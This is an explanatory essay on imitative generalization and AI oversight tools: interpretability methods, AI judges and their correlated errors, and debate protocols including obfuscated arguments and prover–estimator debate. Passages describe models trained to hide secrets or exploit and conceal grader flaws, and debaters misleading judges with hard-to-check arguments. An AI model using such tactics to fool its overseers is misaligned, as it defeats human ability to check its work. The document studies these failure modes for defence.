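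Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest. In one task, GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is". The researchers ran the model on a different year, recorded the activation of a neuron labeled "years", and inserted that value into the original run. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer as if it had been given the other year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels suggested.

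This tested one method on an old model, and single neurons may be the wrong thing to label. Huang and colleagues thought the important structure was probably spread across many neurons. But even the best-scoring labels would have been a poor basis for judging z.

### Asking a model about activations

More recent methods train a language model to take another model's activations, from many neurons at once, and describe them in words. Each description covers what the network represents on one input, whereas a neuron label is meant to hold for every input. Such a description could help with the likelihood judgment for a photograph, but for the human prior, the judge would still need to know how the network behaves in general.

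In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question about a set of activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the network it will read, then learns from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text is positive, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations.

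To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what the activations contain. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In a game called Taboo, for instance, a model gives hints about a word like "moon" but never says it. The oracle receives activations from a conversation in which the word does not appear, and has to name that word.

The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. On a task where the model secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. These results are impressive for an oracle that never saw activations from a secret-keeping model in training. But it still failed to name the Taboo word about four times in five, and nobody has an answer key for the contents of z.

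An oracle's description can also be right when the oracle has only recovered nearby text from the activations. Activations retain much of that text, and the oracle's training teaches it to recover it. For example, an oracle may produce the description "the model is unsure about modular arithmetic" because the phrase "modular arithmetic" appeared a few words earlier. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls this text inversion.

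The researchers designed a test to rule this out. They gave a model either a complete maths problem or one with a necessary fact missing, such as a question asking for a swimming pool's area without giving its length or width. They picked out 54 snippets that could appear in the model's reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". Although the wording was the same, an oracle that read the model's situation from the activations should have given different answers in the two cases.

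The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. In another test, it had to read the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept offering 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369. Across a range of reasoning problems, 49% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic.

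An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations it receives. Some Chinese models know about politically sensitive events but refuse to discuss them. An oracle made from such a model described the events more readily when it received no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, treats the oracle's own knowledge as a separate confound. An oracle might therefore tell a judge of z that a part detects fur because it knows that huskies have fur. She should ask the same question without the activations and give little weight to an answer that stays the same.

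Jakkli and colleagues did find that when they nudged a model slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results came from oracles that answer "no" by default. On one task, an oracle's answers were 50% accurate, but it gave "yes" a higher probability for a random true case than for a random false one 83% of the time.

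Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. Their benchmark score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%, though they say the oracles still hallucinate frequently. They recommend asking the same question several times. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened on only 19.4% of the items.

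This tradeoff would suit an investigator who needs a few reliable leads. It is less useful for judging all of z, because four-fifths of the questions would go unanswered. Requiring agreement also helps only with mistakes that vary between attempts. An oracle that has learned to confuse snow with fur may do so all ten times.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn. *Natural language autoencoders*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that doesn't need such questions. The paper explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. Anthropic therefore trains one model to describe the activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Both models start as copies of the network under study,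 and the first gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) measures success by the fraction of variance explained. This is 0 if the second model does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The paper's systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

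A description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction. Suppose the first model always writes "husky" when the activation encodes snow. The second model can learn that "husky" stands for the snow activation and rebuild it perfectly, on grass as well as on snow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They rely instead on initial training, in which both models train on short analyses written by Claude Opus 4.5. For each analysis, Claude reads a text that breaks off and imagines what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

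To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But this test wouldn't catch "husky" used consistently for snow, because the French translation would still refer to a husky. The researchers also think enough further training would probably produce a code, which is a concern for a z that has to hold up under a much longer search.

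The descriptions contain many false claims. One description of a passage about Korean royal history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Training improved reconstruction but left the rate of false claims roughly unchanged. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

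A language model did this fact-checking by comparing each claim with the passage. Nobody can check claims about the network's internal state this way, so the error rate for those claims, which a judge of z would care about most, is unknown.

Some indirect evidence supports these descriptions. When an early version of the Claude Opus 4.6 model answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. Those mentions suggested a fault in the training data, and the researchers found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In a causal test, they edited a description of a half-finished rhyme so that "rabbit" became "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the network's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

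Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator study a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide this. AI agents with access to the descriptions could identify the cause without seeing the training data. For a judge of z, this suggests using the descriptions to decide where to look, then checking their claims by other means.

### Words the network is ready to say

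Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute a description from the network's own weights, so no second model has to write one. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the network more likely to say, now or later. For an activation h in layer ℓ, the reading is

softmax(W · norm(Jₗ h)).

Here Jₗ records how a small change in layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The function norm rescales the final layer's values, W turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the description.

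Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the network more likely to say from what it leads to in one context. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" while a model counted to five, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the output. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The main check is to swap the pattern for one word with the pattern for another, or suppress the patterns altogether, and see what changes. According to Anthropic, a model with the pattern for "France" active can then recall the country's capital, currency or continent, and the patterns play a causal part in such reasoning. This is better evidence than there was for the neuron labels. But the lens gives only single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider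 its picture approximate and incomplete.

The lens could also mislead a judge of the husky network. If the network can only output breed names, its snow detector affects the answer by making "husky" more likely, so a lens of this kind would label it "husky". That label correctly describes the detector's effect on the answer but leaves out that it responds to snow. The judge would still need the photographs of short-haired dogs in snow and fluffy dogs on grass.

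### How much of the network the labels cover

| Method | What it describes | What checks the description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Each neuron separately | Another model predicts the neuron's activity | Effects on the rest of the network |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Activations on one input | Secrets that researchers planted | Anything nobody asks about |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | One layer at one token | Another model rebuilds the activation; interventions on some examples | Other layers, and 20–40% of the variance |
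| Gurnee and colleagues | Readiness to say particular words | Interventions on the network | Most automatic processing |

The gap in the last row is large. When Anthropic's researchers stopped a model from using the patterns that the lens detects, it still wrote fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but it lost its more complex reasoning. Recognizing a dog at a glance seems more like the automatic processing that survived, so the lens might miss most of what a photo-labelling network has learned.

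Labeling every part of a neural network would take an enormous number of labels. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that are often easier to interpret than neurons, produce far more parts than there are neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that one public collection, covering two fairly small models, would need tens of millions of explanations. Larger models could need hundreds of millions or billions. A person checking one label a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 83 years to check ten million labels and over 8,000 years to check a billion.

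She could check a random sample instead. If all 300 labels in a sample were correct, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels were wrong. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 labels, and one false label on the snow detector is enough to mislabel the huskies in D*. Her assistants would do better to direct her to the parts that most affect the answers, especially where D doesn't distinguish one label from another.

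Describing single inputs also takes a lot of computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and they consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions also depend on which layer the system is trained on. In the audit of the model that exploited its grader, a system trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits of the model but missed the motive behind them.

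A stricter design could stop the undescribed parts of a layer from affecting the answer, as long as no other route bypassed that layer. One model would describe the layer in words, a second would rebuild it from the description, and the rest of the network would run only on the rebuilt version. The network would lose some accuracy, since current reconstructions are incomplete. The search would also more strongly favor descriptions with information hidden in their wording, so the judge would still have to check that "husky" referred to a husky.

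## Choosing and training the assistants

The judge relies on AI assistants whether z is a library or a labelled network, and these assistants are neural networks too. Imitative generalization is meant to let people avoid trusting a network on questions unlike its training examples. In a comment on Christiano's post, jon_crescent asked whether the assistants bring that problem back.

### Assistants trained on D and reused on D*

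Suppose developers train assistants to help people apply z to the photographs in D, where every husky stands on snow. The search uses their help to find the winning world model, z*. People then use the same assistants to apply z* to D*, where the assistants have to pick out the right passages of z* for a husky on grass. Their training provides no evidence that they will do this well, and D* has no labels that people could use to catch mistakes.

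Christiano first defended Mz with the argument described earlier, that scoring the prior should already cover every passage people might consult on D*. jon_crescent accepted this for Mz but replied that the assistants were the problem, because an assistant may have looked up the sentence about fluffy coats thousands of times without ever applying it to a dog on grass.

Christiano then said that developers should never train assistants on D and run them on D*, but should instead train separate assistants for each or train the same assistants on both. jon_crescent agreed at once.

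Developers can train the assistants on D* without labels because the assistants learn to imitate the person's judgments, and she can judge a photograph taken on grass as easily as one on snow. Developers would run amplification on D* from the beginning, starting with her unaided answers to simple questions.

The choice between separate and joint training matters more than the exchange suggests. With separate training, z* is scored with one set of assistants, and people then use it with another. If the assistants for D take "thick coat" to include short, dense fur and the assistants for D* don't, they will give different answers from the same text. Joint training makes the assistants more likely to interpret the text the same way for D and D*, but doesn't ensure it, since a network can tell snow from grass and could learn to treat them differently.

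### Why the assistants don't just search D

jon_crescent still had a doubt. If developers are going to train assistants on D* anyway, and those assistants can search something as large as z, why not let them search D? The commenter saw no major advantage either way unless the lessons of D fit into a much smaller z.

Christiano replied that assistants searching D would have to get at least as much out of it as ordinary training does, without creating new alignment problems, and that somebody still has to work out how. He conceded that his post had been vague about this. jon_crescent found the answer "compelling, though not decisive".

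When another reader asked a similar question, Barnes pointed to the computation needed to go back through the data each time a claim depended on it, as in her example of the two debaters with a physics problem. She thought debate alone could match debate with z only by including subtrees the size of the whole training set at arbitrary points in the argument, which she considered a ridiculous amount of computation.

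Suppose, for illustration, that D* has a million questions and the argument over each includes five claims that depend on patterns in D. Checking every claim takes five million passes through D. If the search for z takes 1,000 passes, it does 1/5,000 as much work. The gap grows when claims depend on other claims. If D has a billion examples and judging each one requires answering a further question about all of D, amplification needs 10¹⁸ lookups for two levels and 10²⁷ for three.

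Debate can spare the judge most of this. If a debater claims that one rule gets more of D right than another, the opponent can repeatedly make him split the disputed data in half and give totals for each half, as in the prime-counting example. Starting from a billion photographs, they reach a single one in about 30 rounds. But an honest debater has to know the correct totals, so he still has to run both rules over all of D.

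Barnes's answer makes z sound like a way to save computation, and the same reader asked whether it added any safety. Barnes thought the distinction between saving computation and adding safety wasn't very clear, because developers can usually trade capability for safety. If answering a question safely takes too much computation, they will be tempted to trust an unchecked answer.

### The cost of imitating a reader

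The proposal may itself also require too much computation. Christiano listed this among its main problems, because learning P(y|x, z) might be much harder than learning to predict y from x. An ordinary network only has to predict the breed from a photograph, using any method that works. The network that imitates the assisted judge has to predict her answer even where z is wrong, and change its prediction correctly when z changes.

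Christiano's partial answer was that the imitation needs to be accurate only for world models close to the current one, which may not be much harder than ordinary prediction. This is plausible as long as the search moves in small steps, but if it rewrote thousands of passages at once, the imitator would have no relevant training.

It would also need different training data. The labels in D already exist, but someone has to produce each judgment of what z implies. If an assisted judgment takes ten minutes, 10,000 of them take about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year for one person. If z changes enough during the search to require 50 new batches of that size, the total is over 40 working years. A large developer could pay for that, but would have to repeat much of the work for every new domain. Nobody has run the full procedure, so nobody knows how its cost compares with ordinary training.

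### What samples from D* guarantee

Developers can hold back some of the assisted judges' answers on D* to test the network that learns to imitate them. If the network disagrees with 20 out of 1,000 held-back answers, it probably disagrees with between 1% and 3% of all the answers the judges would give on D*. This estimate holds however strange the network's prior is, because the test questions come from the same pool as the rest. The test measures only average agreement with the judges, not whether their answers are true.

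A network that gives catastrophic answers rarely enough will usually pass such a test. In an example from Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, it trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of a catastrophic answer each time. The chance that none appears in N checks is

(1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

So it passes about 90% of the time, whether N is a thousand or a million. Over the next 10N questions it has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic answer. It has a 57% chance of passing every check and then failing at least once.

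More checks help only slowly. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1/(10N), developers need about 30N checks without a failure. That is three times the 10N questions they wanted the network to answer, so people could have answered those questions themselves.

The same arithmetic applies to each assistant, and amplification increases the risk because one verdict may depend on many assistants. With N = 10,000, the failure rate in Kokotajlo's example is one in 100,000. If a judge's verdict depends on 1,000 answers from such assistants, about 1% of her verdicts will include a failure. She may catch some of these failures, but one designed to mislead her would probably be hard to notice.

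A network can fail in rare cases without scheming. A reader asked Christiano whether an image classifier trained by this method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. He said it would, because it would only be an efficient imitation of human judgments, as existing classifiers are. He also acknowledged that questions change between training and use, so even average performance can drift.

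How much this matters depends on what is at stake in the questions. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes ones, where developers have to avoid the worst failures. Misidentifying a husky is low-stakes, but a forecast used to decide whether to release a new virus strain from a laboratory is high-stakes.

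"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" proposes having an adversary search for inputs that make a model fail, then training the model on them. The paper tests this on a classifier meant to keep descriptions of injuries out of generated text, and introduces a tool to help the human adversaries. With z*, an adversary could look for photographs in D* where the network's quick answer differs from the assisted judge's slow one, but it may never find a failure that depends on an obscure detail of the input.

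Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, instead train models to prove each answer to a verification algorithm. The algorithm guards against false proofs on every input, so even a rare wrong answer should almost never get through. This would solve Kokotajlo's problem wherever such an algorithm exists, but no algorithm can verify that a careful person who accepted z would answer "husky". The closest substitute is a judge following a debate, but debaters sometimes fool her.

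### Sharing weights with the system that wrote z

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would keep the assistants from learning facts about D when developers optimize them together with z. Christiano replied that they learn only to predict what the person would say. With shared weights, this holds only if developers never use the score on D to adjust the assistants' weights. If the search starts from a network trained on D and the assistants are copies of it, they already encode the link between huskies and snow before their own training. Developers could test for this by deleting everything about huskies from z. If an assistant still steers the judge toward "husky", it is using information from outside z. Assistants from another developer might fail this test too, since almost any language model was trained on text about huskies.

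Shared weights could also bias the human prior if an assistant rates text as plausible because it would have written the same thing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers nor being told which model wrote them explained this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own output even when grading against explicit criteria, and more strongly when they recognized it.

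Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that earlier studies confused self-preference with style and quality, because the judges were reading generated text. In their own experiments, the judges scored selections instead, and self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told where a selection came from. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

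These findings are compatible if judges recognize their own writing by its style. Developers should therefore hide which system wrote z, but that may not be enough when z is text. Having a third model paraphrase the passages would disguise the style but might lose a qualification, such as the exemption for obese dogs. Using assistants with different weights is simpler, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family.

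### Assistants from another developer

Assistants from another company would not share weights, but they could still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports a similar trend in a study of more than 130 models.

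Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

The cost of shared errors can be expressed as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

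n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. As n grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ, so adding similar judges soon stops helping.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The best methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. These errors still matter, because the judge of z also needs assistants that read sentences as people do.

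*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family helped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found no such benefit among leading models, whose errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. The table includes their panels.

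| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

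Even assistants that are different kinds of systems may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another type of automated judge.

In the case of z, suppose each of two assistants misses the footnote about body weight 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as among the three leading models, both miss it 6% of the time. If the correlation is 0.07, the average between a leading model and a small open one in the same experiments, both miss it 1.6% of the time.

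This seems to favour pairing a strong assistant with a weak one, but the weak one makes more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues compared panels on two datasets. On one, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote and the mixed panel reached 91.5%. On the other, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. In the code and logic debates described earlier, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A weak assistant may therefore be more useful for suggesting passages to look at than for voting on what they imply.

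Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before relying on agreement. For z, the examples could be questions about a short world model that people have read in full. Developers could then choose assistants that rarely miss the same passages. With a library-sized z, assistants might share other mistakes that a short test would miss, such as overlooking connections between distant volumes.

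## Guarding against a world model that only looks right to the assisted judge

Even well-chosen assistants will leave the judge with some mistaken views about z. A random mistake would probably do little harm if she were judging a single world model that nobody had optimized. But the search compares a huge number of candidates and keeps whichever scores highest, so it favours the ones she overrates.

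### How the search finds the judge's errors

In the husky example, the white-pixels rule trails the wolf-like-dog rule by 12 units. It wins if an error raises its log prior by more than 12, which means the judge finds it over 160,000 times more plausible than she should. Nobody would make that mistake if the rule were stated in a plain sentence. In a library or a labelled network, though, the same rule can take many forms, and it wins if the search finds just one that she overrates that much.

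If her errors on different versions of the rule are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 3 units, she overrates about one version in 32,000 by more than 12 units. A search that tries 100 versions has a 0.3% chance of finding one of these, but a search that tries a million will find about 32. A search that uses gradients doesn't have to find them by chance. If "thick pale fur" sounds slightly better to her than "pale background", the search keeps that change and tries another.

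Much smaller errors in the likelihood judgment can still matter, because they count once per photograph. If D has 1,000 photographs, the 12 units are equivalent to 0.012 per photograph. The white-pixels rule would tie with its rival if her assistants made the correct label for each photograph look 1.2% more probable under that rule than it is, and made no such error for the rival.

Good candidates offer some protection. The more detailed description of a husky scored −18, 19 units ahead of the white-pixels rule. With the same random errors, only about one version in eight billion would close that gap. Real errors are unlikely to follow this random pattern, however, since a single misunderstanding can shift a score by any number of units.

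### Retraining the models of human judgment

The search mostly consults models that imitate the assisted judge, and these models make errors. Suppose they were trained on candidates written in plain language, and the search reaches a version of the white-pixels rule written as a technical note on coat reflectance. The judge would give it a log prior of −25, but the model was trained on nothing like it and predicts −10. This raises the rule's total from −37 to −22, so it beats the wolf-like-dog rule, whose total is −25.

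Barnes therefore has people keep judging the current candidates during the search. When the judge sees the technical note, she gives it −25, developers retrain the model on her answer, and the note no longer ranks first. This works only if she judges new candidates about as fast as the search reaches ones unlike those already judged.

Retraining brings the model's answers closer to the assisted judge's but doesn't correct her mistakes. If she also says −10, the model learns to reproduce that error more accurately.

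Good average accuracy isn't enough either. A model could be right to within one unit on 999 candidates out of 1,000, and the search would pick the one it got wrong. So before freezing z*, developers should get a new judgment of it from people and assistants who took no part in the search.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate should help, because an opponent gains by exposing whatever the judge has missed. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people debated physics questions before human judges, including questions about an iceberg and a ball on a string.

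The dishonest debaters misled the judge by avoiding precise answers, drawing false implications from true statements, and making ambiguous claims whose meaning they settled later. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to deal with each tactic.

The scoring rule for probabilities also had to change. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the honest debater averages −0.10 and the dishonest one −0.18, because the dishonest debater gets a large penalty in the rare cases when the claim is false.

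The debate trials produced no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long case for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater can tell which. Irving and others had already raised this possibility in theory, and the trials showed that people can often construct such arguments in ordinary language.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be very hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has prime factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none below a number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are. Splitting the range again doesn't help him. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, the theory gave the opponent unlimited computing power, so he could always choose the half that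 was wrong.

They don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than checking the proof behind the test, so failing to find factors means little. The judge had no such clue in their physics arguments.

To construct an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that supports his answer and is probably true if the answer is right, but has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues for it, then repeats the process. If his answer is wrong and he has made ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, and he needn't know which.

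The honest debater may know from long experience with similar problems that the conclusion is wrong, but that experience doesn't show him which step of the dishonest argument fails, because the argument takes a different route from his. An AI debater could have the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in the AI system's own terms but far too long to produce in a form that people can judge. For instance, if the readable form needed the square of the original number of steps, a billion steps would become 10¹⁸.

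The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano had around 30 claims after expanding less than half the tree for one of the honest physics arguments. If the full argument needed 60 independent claims and the judge was 99% sure of each, she would be only 55% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent could then say there must be a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument.

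A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could challenge any unsupported sentence in the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Another suggestion was to debate whether an argument is obfuscated. She thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might have reasons that are hard to convey, such as a feeling that one approach to a physics problem makes things messy.

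She also said that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. The trials therefore show that the problem arises in practice, but give little idea of how common it would be in other subjects or with AI debaters.

### Why a large world model is vulnerable

Barnes and Christiano hoped that imitative generalization could help with this problem, because debaters could cite z for patterns that no step-by-step argument can easily justify. But the judge needs debate or amplification to decide whether z is plausible, so the same problem arises when she judges the prior. Amplification has a related problem when a judge splits a question into subquestions that her assistants can't answer.

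A flaw is also easy to hide in a library. Suppose z contains 100 billion sentences and ten of them contain important errors. If the assistants check 10,000 sentences at random, they have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding any of the ten.

Flaws can end up in z without anyone putting them there on purpose. Those the assistants can locate lower z's score, so the search tends to remove them and leave the ones they can't locate. The white-pixels rule might remain as hundreds of reasonable-sounding statements about coat colour, reflected light and the brightness of photographs of northern breeds, which together imply that a pale lower half means "husky". An opponent could be sure that this conclusion was wrong and still be unable to identify a false statement.

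In this case he can also edit a photograph so that the same dog stands on grass, and show the judge that z now implies a different breed. She can then see that something in z is wrong without knowing which sentence it is. This works when a bad z has a consequence that a person would recognize as absurd, which may not be true for a forecast about the economy in ten years' time.

### The rules of prover–estimator debate

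In prover–estimator debate, the protocol with a safety margin mentioned earlier, nobody has to locate the flaw. The estimator only has to express a sensible amount of doubt about each subclaim. In the corrected version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give these rules:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
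3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim would then be true.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the next claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. When the claim is simple enough, the prover again says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and a person judges the claim directly.

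The prover's payoff for each claim is

w · s · (v − p),

where p is the estimator's probability for the claim and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's call s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows by a factor of ρ with each split, and reaches 1 for the person's verdict. The prover also gets an opening payment of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of splits, if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches his answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

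Suppose z implies that a photograph shows a husky, and the prover says so. He splits the claim into three subclaims, that the ears, the coat and the tail each match the description in z. The claim counts as true if at least two subclaims are true, and in fact all three are. With ρ = 2 and one split, the prover's average payoffs are as follows.

| Estimator's probabilities | Opening | After the split | Person's verdict | Total |
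|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everything (the truth) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for "husky", then 90% for each feature | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 20% for "husky", then 47% for each feature | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

In both the second and third rows, the estimator lies and does worse than if he had told the truth. In the second, he treats the features as independent and contradicts his own opening figure. In the third, he chooses probabilities that agree with that figure, but the person's verdict exposes the lie.

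Suppose the prover's answer is false, and he splits it into ten statements that must all be true for the answer to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to pick the false one and would fail nine times in ten. Here the estimator gives the conclusion 0% and each statement 90%. If the prover chooses a statement and calls 90% too low, he gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average he gains nothing.

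### The theorem and what it requires

The main theorem has two parts. If the prover knows the answers to all his subclaims and his argument is stable, he can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever the estimator does. And for any strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that limits his average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover who is right more often can therefore earn more. This is a result about averages, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

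Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. It matters only for accepting true claims, since the estimator can defeat false ones without it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proved in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that, under the original rules, stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. They add that someone has to know that the evidence is independent, which four paraphrases of the same sentence about huskies would not be.

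The estimator's computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, q. It includes a factor of q·2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by describing a procedure for constructing it, but nobody can run the procedure because each step needs the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar estimator.

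### Criticisms and a first experiment

In comments on the 2025 summary, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. A judge can always protect herself by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to protect the judge without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes said the new protocol did not solve the examples from the physics trials. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people.

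This criticism seems right. Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because most things the debaters know can be supported by a compact, stable argument. The other is that someone may find a protocol for recognizing when the debaters could have found a flaw.

Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities, as two copies of one model would. A stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator can't defend against. This complicates the choice of assistants. If the system that wrote z is more capable than both debaters, z may contain flaws that only that system could find.

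In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they believe is the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. They used reading-comprehension questions and three small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

The training failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover hardly changed from its starting model. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

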